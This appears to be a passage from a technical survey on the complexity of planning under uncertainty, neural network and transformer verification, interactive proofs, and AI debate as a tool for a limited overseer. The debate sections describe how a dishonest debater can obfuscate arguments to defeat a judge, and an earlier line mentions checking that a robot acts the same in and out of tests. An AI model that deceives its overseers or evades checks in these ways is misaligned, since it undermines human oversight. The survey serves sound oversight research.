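Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches a target with probability above a given threshold when runs have no time limit. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that the problem is undecidable even for an agent that receives no signals, and that the length of a solution cannot be bounded in advance. In the proof, the agent's actions must write out the computation of an arbitrary program, and hidden random events determine which parts of the record are checked. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best value by ignoring distant steps, but the exact threshold question remains undecidable.

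For omega-regular objectives, the difficulty of the problem depends heavily on what the agent may eventually learn. The table combines results from *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) with results on multi-environment MDPs, in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know which of several listed environments it is in.

| Question | General POMDP | Revealing POMDP | Multi-environment MDP |
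|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach a target with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | In EXPTIME | PSPACE-complete |
| Can it reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1? | Undecidable | In EXPTIME | In PSPACE |
| Can it meet an omega-regular objective with probability 1? | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| What is its best probability of meeting the objective, approximately? | Undecidable | In EXPTIME | In PSPACE or EXPSPACE, depending on how the input writes probabilities |

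Whether an agent can reach a target with probability 1 is decidable because it depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. An algorithm can track the set of possible states, and N states have only 2^N such sets. Getting arbitrarily close to 1 can also depend on how likely the states are. In the example of the robot at the two doors, both doors remain possible after any number of reports, so the set never changes, but the robot can make its chance of error as small as it likes by waiting longer.

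In a revealing POMDP, every visited state has some chance of being fully visible to the agent. For example, a central system might broadcast the status of all 20 doors in 1% of steps. After each broadcast the agent knows the exact state, so its uncertainty can't build up forever.

The unlocked door belongs in the last column, because staff choose the door once and keep it for the whole shift. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, explain that the agent's uncertainty about such a fixed fact never increases on average. Their algorithm discards environments that have become very unlikely, which barely changes the value, until it reaches an ordinary MDP. The same complexity bounds hold if an adversary, rather than chance, picks the environment. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) shows that deciding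 whether the agent can meet its objective with probability arbitrarily close to 1 takes polynomial time when the number of environments is fixed. Approximating smaller probabilities is NP-hard even with two environments. Suilen (2024), in *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs*, gives the PSPACE result for probability 1. If staff lock and unlock doors during the shift, the hidden fact keeps changing and these guarantees no longer apply.

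Limiting the agent's memory helps only if the limit is small and fixed, the case covered in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024). Asadi and colleagues note that the question remains undecidable if the agent can use any finite amount of memory.

### Agents that see different things

In a decentralized POMDP, several agents share one reward, but each chooses its actions using only its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves that finite-horizon planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP.

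The reduction starts from the problem of covering a huge grid with tiles from a given list so that neighboring tiles match. The environment picks two squares at random, one bit at a time, and each robot observes one of them. Each robot then names a tile. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square or tiles that don't match for adjacent squares. A further rule fixes the tile in one corner. For a grid with 2^100 squares on a side, picking the squares takes 400 steps. The model remains small because its state records only how the two squares relate, not their positions.

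A robot that saw both squares could choose a new pair of matching tiles each time. Two robots that can't confer have to agree beforehand on a tile for each of the 2^200 squares. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief, and notes that making all observations public through a channel removes the jump. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies easier cases, some solvable in polynomial time, in which the agents' movements and observations are independent and the agents pursue specific goals.

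### When only the human knows the reward

An assistance game is a decentralized problem with much simpler hidden information. In the version from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows which of a set Θ of possible rewards is the real one. Both see the world's state and each other's actions.

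Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies for the human and the robot reduces to solving a single-agent POMDP. The single agent is a coordinator who knows only what the robot knows. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that says what to do for each possible reward. The human's action then updates the coordinator's belief about the reward. Because the human sees everything the robot sees, she can compute that belief too. The POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so 20 world states and 10 possible rewards give 200. In a general decentralized problem, the hidden state would also have to include each agent's history of observations.

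The number of rules for the human can still be very large. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking task in which the human adds bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing at each step. Two possible recipes allow 16 rules, but 10 recipes allow about a million. Its algorithm avoids searching through the rules. A plan for the robot already specifies its response to each human action, so the algorithm can compute the human's best action for each recipe directly. This preserves optimality, and it also works with a model of an imperfect human, provided the model predicts her actions from the values of those actions.

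Even a single exchange can be hard to plan. Suppose a nurse has three buttons for signalling a robot and 12 possible requests, and each trip the robot can make satisfies some of them. Choosing which three trips the buttons should stand for, so that they satisfy as many requests as possible, is the maximum coverage problem. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use this problem to show that guaranteeing more than a fraction 1 − 1/e of the best reward, about 63%, is NP-hard. They also give efficient algorithms that approach this fraction over repeated exchanges, as long as the requests don't depend on what the human and robot do.

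Other recent work looks for easier cases or relies on search. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) plans as if the robot will know the goal after one step. This method is exact when the human and the robot can independently work out an unambiguous match between goals and actions. Three buttons can't provide such a match for 12 requests. *AssistanceZero* (2025) fixes a model of the human, so the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed on the paper's building task, but a tree search using learned predictions of the human's reward and actions trained an effective assistant.

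The reduction to one agent depends on the robot having no private information. If the robot has sensors that the human can't read, the human can't compute the robot's belief. An overseer of a more capable system is likely to be in that position, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave this case for future work.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that no algorithm can keep regret low in every environment if some contain traps (mistakes with permanent consequences). On the landing from section 5, a learner that commits to either call button ends up in the sealed basement in one of the two possible buildings, and a learner that never presses a button makes no deliveries. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via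 Asking for Help* (2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

A designer can still ask for the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximizes expected reward given a prior probability for each environment. If there are no traps and the environments are listed explicitly, posterior sampling approaches that policy efficiently. It repeatedly draws an environment at random from the current belief, follows that environment's best policy for a while, and updates the belief.

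Posterior sampling can perform badly when there are traps. Suppose a robot averages 0.95 deliveries per trip by the stairs and 1 by a working lift, but there is a 10% chance that the lift is faulty and will trap the robot forever on its first ride. Taking the lift then averages 0.9 in the long run, which is worse than always taking the stairs. But the lift works in 90% of posterior sampling's early draws, so the robot eventually takes it.

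Computing the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard when there are traps, even if every environment is deterministic. The proof again uses a hidden clause. Each clause of a formula is a possible environment, and all are equally likely. The robot sets the variables one at a time and reaches safety as soon as a setting makes the environment's clause true. If no setting does, it falls into a trap. Until it reaches safety, it sees the same thing in every environment, so its policy amounts to a single truth assignment. Its chance of reaching safety is the share of clauses that this assignment satisfies. Even getting within 0.1 of the best possible chance is therefore NP-hard, by the seven-eighths result in section 1.

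Kosoy lets the learner delegate some actions to an advisor who knows how to avoid the traps. This restores a sublinear regret bound (one that grows more slowly than time) for a finite list of finite MDPs. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers a learner that has no advisor but may abstain from acting. Its cautious algorithm achieves sublinear regret when situations come from a fixed distribution, but the paper also proves two impossibility results on what caution can achieve.

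### Specifications that must hold in every model

A designer who can't assign probabilities to the possible models can require good performance in all of them. A robust MDP specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, and each policy is judged by its worst value over the set. The set is rectangular if the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes how, for rectangular sets, standard algorithms need only be changed to use the worst local probabilities in each update.

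Assuming that uncertain probabilities vary independently can make a policy look worse than it is. Suppose a corridor has two doors and one porter, who stands at one of them. The attended door always opens, and the other opens half the time. Wherever the porter stands, the robot gets through both doors on its first attempt with probability 0.5. A rectangular set lets each door's probability vary independently, so if it includes both of these cases, it must also include the case where neither door is attended. This lowers the guarantee to 0.25.

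Without rectangularity, even verification can be hard. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) reports a theorem by Wiesemann and colleagues that deciding whether a fixed policy's worst-case value exceeds a threshold is strongly NP-hard. One unknown quantity may affect many states, so finding the worst model can be a combinatorial problem. But the theorem doesn't cover every non-rectangular set. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a method for evaluating policies when a single bound limits the total deviation from a reference model.

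Several 2026 papers give strongly polynomial algorithms for rectangular sets when the discount factor is fixed. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives one for sets that limit the change in each individual probability. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) adds sets that limit the sum of the changes, and proves hardness results for curved sets such as Euclidean balls. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, October 2026) adds general intervals and Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move between states.

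*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) identified linear programming as the remaining obstacle for all rectangular sets with flat sides. The strongly polynomial algorithm that OpenAI released in November removes that obstacle.

Adding a budget makes robust planning hard again. The linear program in Section 6 handles expected budgets, but *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that deciding whether some policy stays within budget in every model is NP-hard, even if the set of models is rectangular.

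Omega-regular objectives remain manageable if the agent sees the state. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robust MDP with a flat-sided, rectangular uncertainty set is equivalent to a stochastic game against the environment. In August this placed the problem in both NP and coNP. The polynomial algorithm for stochastic games that Kalai reported in November puts it in P. If the agent can't see the state, approximating the best guaranteed probability of meeting the objective is undecidable, even for a requirement as simple as staying out of the ward. But deciding whether some policy keeps the robot out on every possible run is EXPTIME-complete.

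## Verifying a policy that is a neural network

The checks in earlier sections mostly start from an explicit model and a policy written as a table or a short program. A robot that steers by camera usually has a neural network as its policy, and the network has too many possible inputs to list. Even at 10 by 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels, there are about 10^241 possible grayscale images. A verifier therefore has to reason from the network's weights.

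### Can the network produce a forbidden output?

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. Most theorems use ReLU(z) = max(0, z) for this function. A ReLU neuron is active when its total is at least 0, and otherwise it outputs 0.

The basic verification problem, reachability, is to decide whether a network maps any input in a given region to an output in a forbidden region. Linear inequalities define both regions. For the hospital robot, the input region could be all images that differ from a photo of the ward door by at most 1% in each pixel. An output would be forbidden if "go in" scores higher than every other move. An input that produces a forbidden output is a counterexample. If the input region contains none, the network is safe throughout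 that region.

A tiny network from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, computes the larger of two numbers with three neurons:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network becomes a linear function. With the first two active and the third inactive, for example, the output is x₁, which can't exceed 1. Three neurons have eight such patterns, and we can check each one for forbidden outputs by solving a linear program.

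The same idea shows that reachability is in NP, because the pattern of active neurons serves as a short proof of a "yes" answer. It also shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, because the number of patterns is then limited too.

### Why reachability is NP-hard

The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, and two kinds of small circuit make up the rest of the network.

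- ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) is the distance from x to ½. Within the allowed range it equals ½ only if x is 0 or 1, and otherwise it is smaller.
- For a clause such as "a or b or not c", the circuit is 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))). When the inputs are 0 or 1, it gives 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. It never exceeds 1.

The network's output is the sum of all these circuits. For the mapmaker's formula from section 1, with 150 variables and 410 clauses, the sum can't exceed 150 × ½ + 410 = 485. It reaches 485 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Setting every input to ½ satisfies all the clause circuits, but the variable circuits then add 0 instead of 75. The network, which has 150 inputs, 710 ReLU neurons and one output, can therefore produce 485 if and only if the map has a three-coloring. Trying every pattern of active neurons would mean solving more than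 10^213 linear programs.

Guy Katz and colleagues published a reduction of this kind in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof. The hardness half allowed fractional inputs that didn't correspond to any true-or-false assignment. The membership half relied on guessing an input and running the network on it, without showing that a suitable input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Guessing which neurons are active avoids this problem, because the digit bound then follows from a standard fact about linear programs.

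Restricting the network's shape or weights does little to make verification easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer of ReLU neurons and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values. The problem also remains NP-complete for deep networks in which no layer has more than four neurons.

### When the network runs again and again

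A controller acts at every step, and each action affects its next input. We can combine the controller and a model of the building into one network N that maps the current situation to the next. Verifying the controller then means deciding whether applying N repeatedly ever leads from a given starting region into a forbidden one.

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows how the answer depends on the time limit, even when N has only four neurons per layer and both regions are boxes.

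| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T steps, with T written in unary (as T tally marks) | NP-complete |
| T steps, with T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

The first two rows differ only in whether the step limit is written in tally marks or in binary. A limit of one billion takes a billion tally marks but only 30 binary digits, so simulating that many steps takes time exponential in the length of the binary input.

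The proof builds a network that simulates a computer with an unlimited tape of zeros and ones. The network stores the tape in the digits of two numbers, one for each side of the computer's current position. The digits are in base 4, with 1 for a zero and 3 for a one, so the tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 0.313 in base 4, or 0.859375. Any tape that starts with a zero gives a number of at most ½, and any that starts with a one gives at least ¾. The network can therefore read the first cell with a function that rises from 0 to 1 between ½ and ¾. Binary would leave no such gap, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, and the first digit jumps at ½ while a ReLU network can only change continuously. To remove the first cell of the example tape, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 0.4375, or 0.13 in base 4.

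Most numbers, such as 0.6, encode no tape, but a verifier's starting region is a solid box that includes them. Any continuous function that maps the whole box to valid tapes must send every point to the same tape. Bournez and colleagues therefore reserve one of the four coordinates as a flag, which rises above zero and stays there if the simulation reads an invalid digit. The forbidden region is the set of states in which the simulated computer has halted and the flag is still zero, so the network can enter it only by simulating a real computation that halts.

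Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the early 1990s that recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from step to step, can simulate any computer. Their construction that stores the program in the initial state needs carefully encoded starting values. The new result covers solid regions, which are what practical verifiers accept.

All of this assumes numbers with unlimited digits. A 32-bit number can hold only 16 cells of tape, and four such numbers can take at most 2^128 combinations of values. A recurrent network with fixed precision is therefore a finite automaton, though usually a huge one. A checker needs only polynomial memory to decide whether the network ever reaches a forbidden state, because it stores just the current state and a step count.

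Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh or GELU instead of ReLU, and exact questions about them can lead to equations that nobody knows how to decide. Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between. This version is NP-complete for networks with six neurons per layer and any common smooth function.

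### Transformers and the doubly exponential counter

Language models are transformers, which read a sequence of symbols called tokens. In an attention layer, each position assigns scores to other positions and collects information from them. Real models use softmax attention, which averages this information and gives more weight to positions with higher scores. Theorists often study unique-hard attention, where each position copies information only from the highest-scoring position, and ties go to either the leftmost or the rightmost position by a fixed rule.

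Suppose such a transformer accepts an input if a certain number at the last position is positive, and let accepting stand for producing a forbidden output. Verifying the model then means showing that it accepts no input of any length. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the problem, whether or not P equals NP.

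Their proof uses transformers that accept only inputs with a long, rigid structure. Take a counter of n = 4 bits, and require the input to begin like this:

0000a#0001b#0010a#0011b#…

Every block contains a counter value, a letter for the contents of one memory cell, and the mark "#". At each "#", attention retrieves the previous "#" and its counter value, and the network checks that the count has gone up by one. After 1111 the count returns to 0000, which starts a new row of cells. The network must also compare each cell with the one directly above it. To find that cell, it uses attention to score every earlier "#" by how many of its counter bits match the current ones. Earlier blocks in the same column tie for the top score, and the rightmost rule picks the latest, which is in the row just above.

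The network grows only polynomially with n, but each row has 2^n cells. A row can hold a computer's memory, and the next row can hold that memory one step later. Deciding whether an accepted input exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether a computer with exponentially large memory ever accepts, so the problem is EXPSPACE-hard.

The rows can also form a counter. With n = 4, a row's 16 cells can store a 16-bit number, and local rules can require each row's number to be one more than the number in the row above, from all zeros to all ones. That takes 65,536 rows of 96 symbols, so the shortest accepted input has about 6.3 million symbols. With n = 10, the counter takes 2^1024 rows, or about 10^308. On every shorter input, the network behaves like one that never accepts anything, so tests on those inputs can't distinguish the two.

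In the other direction, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the numbers inside the transformer fit in polynomially many bits. This lets them convert the transformer into an equivalent LTL formula of at most exponential size, and checking whether any run satisfies the formula takes memory polynomial in that size. For some transformers, any equivalent formula is exponentially larger than the transformer, and any equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially larger. Converting a transformer into an automaton to use the methods of section 4 can therefore be infeasible even for a small network. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete.

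### What the transformer model leaves out

The proof depends on the rightmost rule. If each position can attend only to earlier positions and ties go to the leftmost, attention keeps returning to the first row, and the complexity drops to NEXP. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), finite-precision transformers with soft attention and no position encodings recognize the same sets of inputs as those with the leftmost rule, so the EXPSPACE result may overstate the difficulty for softmax models. This isn't certain because two kinds of network can recognize the same sets while differing greatly in size, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the size question open for softmax. They also cite a 2025 result by Marco Sälzer and colleagues that verification is NEXP-hard for fixed-precision transformers that mix soft and hard attention, so NEXP-hardness doesn't come from the rightmost rule alone.

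Soft attention can simulate hard attention under some conditions. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) gives constructions that either sharpen the scores as the input gets longer or use position encodings that grow without limit. A model with fixed-precision numbers can't do either indefinitely.

Language models also generate text and use it as input, whereas the transformers in the theorem only accept or reject. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) mentions a recent proof that a class of softmax transformers can carry out any computation if allowed to write out intermediate steps. Without a limit on those steps, no algorithm could decide in general whether such a model ever produces a given token.

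Unlimited precision makes verification undecidable even when the transformer generates no text. Bergsträßer and colleagues report that Sälzer and others proved this in 2026 for softmax attention and for average-hard attention, which divides its weight equally among top-scoring positions. The transformers in that result have no position encodings. Their numbers have finitely many digits on any one input, but the number of digits may grow with the input's length. Longer inputs can require more digits because an averaging layer can compute the share of tokens of a certain kind, and distinguishing 500,000 in a million from 500,001 takes more digits than distinguishing 5 in ten from 6.

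Deployed models have limited precision and input length, so the undecidability results don't apply to them. If the input may contain at most L tokens, with L written in unary, the problem is in NP, because a forbidden prompt is short and can be checked by running the model once. The problem is also NP-hard, because attention layers can collect the last 150 symbols at the final position and later layers can evaluate the mapmaker's formula on them. If the model generates text within a fixed window of L tokens, polynomial memory is enough, as it is for the fixed-precision recurrent network. These bounds guarantee that an algorithm exists, but not that it finishes in a practical amount of time. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens.

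### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verification tools each year at VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track. It proved the network safe on the given region in 1,982 of these and found counterexamples in the other 1,182. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

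These tools first compute bounds on what each neuron can output. In Bollig's three-neuron example, bounding each neuron separately gives an output range of 0 to 2, which doesn't rule out an output of 1.5. The verifier then splits the problem according to whether the first neuron is active. The output is x₁ in one case and x₂ in the other, and neither exceeds 1. In the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially, but good bounds often make most of them unnecessary.

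| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Random satisfiability formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The satisfiability benchmark uses essentially the reduction above, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of it despite the worst-case hardness.

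The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. In some of the VGG16 problems, only one pixel can change, which leaves most neurons' states fixed. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, but their attention layers multiply variables together, and every pixel may change by 1/255. The transformer benchmark also excludes problems that a basic method could verify and those where a standard attack found a counterexample, so the 61.5% score is for deliberately difficult cases.

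Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 vision-transformer problems were safe. This is weak evidence that ACT proved them safe, because the filtering had removed nearly all known unsafe cases, so a tool that always answered "safe" might score just as well. ACT was penalized for ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, and the winner also received one penalty, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

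As is usual for a problem in NP, a false alarm is easier to catch than a false assurance, because the judges can run the network on the supposed counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs of safety. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round them, so an output very close to the boundary can be safe in the proof and forbidden on a particular machine.

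Training a network to be verifiable makes verification easier, but some problems remain hard. In one group's tests of six image classifiers trained this way, about 5% of 60,000 robustness problems remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard tools need the weights and the matrices of bounds to fit on a single graphics processor. Their paper, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapts methods from large-scale training to spread them over several.

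Verifying larger networks usually requires giving up completeness. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the verifiers that scale are mostly sound but incomplete, so they never wrongly certify a network but may fail to reach an answer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that the next token of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. At a distance of 0.002, with the more cautious of two safety margins, certification succeeded for 40% of 50 samples.

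GPT-3, released in 2020, a year after GPT-2, had 175 billion parameters. That is about 1,400 times as many as the smallest GPT-2 model and more than two million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Leading developers have mostly stopped publishing the sizes of their models. The certified property covers only one token after one prompt and its close neighbors, which is much narrower than anything an overseer would want to know.

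### Which properties can be stated

A verifier needs a mathematical description of the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. Bollig observes that nobody can write down which images show a dog, and that anyone who could would hardly need a neural network. What people can state are mostly properties that avoid describing the meaning of the input:

- Robustness: small changes to a given image don't change its classification.
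- Monotonicity: raising a certain input never lowers the output. In one competition benchmark, for example, a larger database query must not get a smaller estimate.
- Output limits: a network's predictions for a power grid don't violate the grid's physical constraints by more than a set amount.
- Fairness: two loan applicants who differ only in a protected attribute get the same decision.

Fairness, like the hyperproperties in section 4, is a property of two runs, so a verifier needs two copies of the network. The competition's new specification format supports this directly. Section 4's requirement that a robot act the same in and out of tests has the same form. To check this for a single decision, the verifier gives both copies the same input except for the test flag and looks for a case where they choose different moves. This works only if the flag is a separate input. When the robot has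 to infer from a camera image that it is in a test, nobody can say which pixels to vary.

"Stay out of the ward" raises a similar problem. The rule is easy to state when the input includes the robot's position, but for a camera-based policy the specification would have to describe every image in which the ward door is ahead. One workaround is to put a second network, which generates images, in front of the one being verified. In one competition benchmark, the generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a car at that distance, and the other network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier then only has to consider five inputs, and the leading tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. The guarantee covers every picture the generator can produce from those inputs, but a real camera may record images that the generator would never produce.

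Another benchmark, for language, has the same gap. A language model converts sentences into lists of numbers, and a small classifier uses these to decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems, which concern boxes drawn around the lists for paraphrases of a sentence. They verified the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that feeds it. A new paraphrase has no guarantee if the language model places it outside the box.

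## What a limited overseer can check with help

The tools in section 8 search for a proof or a counterexample on their own. An overseer can also ask a more capable system to supply the proof and then only check it. This works for the mapmaker's three-coloring, which is easy to check once found, and for mathematical proofs if a computer does the checking. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. In 2026 the company's model Claude wrote a version with 13 million lines in 11 days. No person has to read those lines, because the proof checker Lean checks them mechanically.

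It is harder to help with the opposite claim, that a map has no three-coloring, because coNP statements seem to have no short proofs.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weak verifier. The prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, but no matter how it answers, it must fail with high probability to convince the verifier of a false one. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE.

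The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lance Fortnow and three colleagues had found shortly before. Suppose the prover claims that the formula "a or b" has three solutions. The expression a + b − ab equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all four assignments should be 3.

1. The prover sums over b only and sends the result, g(a) = a + 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
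2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 7. The prover now has to show that the sum over b is g(7) = 8.
3. The prover sends h(b) = 7 − 6b. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8 and picks a random b, say 4.
4. The verifier computes a + b − ab at a = 7 and b = 4. The result is −17, which equals h(4), so the verifier accepts.

A prover that claims four solutions has to send a different line in step 1, such as a + 1.5. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so when the verifier picks a random value for a, the prover is almost certainly left with another false claim to defend. The verifier catches it at the end with its own calculation.

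For the mapmaker's formula, a prover can show in 150 rounds that there are no solutions. If the verifier does the arithmetic modulo a 64-bit prime, the probability that it accepts a false claim is below one in 100 trillion. The verifier's work is modest, but the prover may have to add up 2^150 terms.

### When a step depends on human judgment

Step 4 works because the verifier has the formula and can evaluate it at a = 7, even though 7 is neither true nor false. Many questions about AI systems contain steps that only a person can judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses the example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right by human standards. A lawyer can judge whether passage 12 is acceptable but can't say what the verdict would be if the passage's truth value were 7.

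Complexity theorists model such a judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle, and IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Fortnow describes a 2026 paper in which Bouland and colleagues construct an oracle that lets quantum computers efficiently solve a problem that has no interactive proof, even when the prover and verifier can consult the oracle too. Without an oracle, every problem that quantum computers can solve efficiently has an interactive proof.

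A better protocol cannot fix this for all computations either. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that some oracle computations have no efficient interactive proof. Suppose the question is whether the number of acceptable passages among 10,000 is even. A prover can reverse the answer by lying about one passage, and a verifier who rechecks 100 passages at random misses the lie 99% of the time.

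### Debate

A second prover can point out the lie. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a human judges. If the judge answers alone, the questions the judge can settle correspond to P. If one system may make a supporting statement, they correspond to NP. Each further statement adds another alternation between "there is a move" and "for every reply", as in the section 4 game where an agent and its environment take turns setting variables. With polynomially many statements and optimal play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE.

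This result relativizes, meaning that it still holds when the computation can put questions to an outside source, such as a person. Suppose one debater claims that a program gives a certain answer after 2^30 steps, about a billion, and states what the program's memory contains halfway through. If the claim is false, at least one half of the run must contain an error, and the opponent picks a half that does. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 30 rounds a single step is left for the judge to check. That step may be a question to a person, because it only has to be evaluated on ordinary inputs.

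Later work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano added cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of a debater that can't coordinate their answers. One debater can then rely on an exponentially long proof that nobody writes out. The opponent names a place where the proof fails, and the copies must give matching accounts of that place. This raises debate's complexity class to NEXP.

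The judge also needs to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, for inputs of n bits, a judge who inspects a number of transcript bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing some fixed advice for each input length.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE. Optimal play is the most demanding assumption. In the halving example, an honest debater may have to run the whole computation to know which half is wrong, and a PSPACE computation can take exponentially many steps.

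### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits the honest debater to polynomial time. In the simplest case, the task is a procedure that a person could carry out step by step with enough time, such as judging 10,000 passages of a contract in order and combining the verdicts. One debater writes out the result of every step, the other points to one faulty step, and the person checks only that step. The honest debater does about as much work as the procedure requires, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

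Somebody must be able to specify the procedure for these protocols to work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect their protocols to process-based feedback, which supervises a system's reasoning instead of only its final answer. A system that reached an answer by intuition may have no record of its reasoning to supervise. If the judgments used in the procedure are random, as people's often are, small changes in their probabilities also must not change the outcome too much.

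A debater can also cause difficulty by breaking a claim into smaller claims of its own choosing. Suppose a dishonest debater says that a 617-digit number is prime, and splits this into a thousand claims, each saying that the number has no factors in a particular range. If the number is the product of two large primes, a quick test shows that it is not prime, so the honest debater knows that one of the claims is false. But finding the false claim means factoring the number, which no published method can do in a reasonable time at that size. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

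Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into parts, and the estimator assigns each part a probability instead of naming the false one. The prover gains only by showing that these probabilities are wrong. If the prover can't find the factor either, it can't do this, so the honest side needs only about as much computing power as its opponent.

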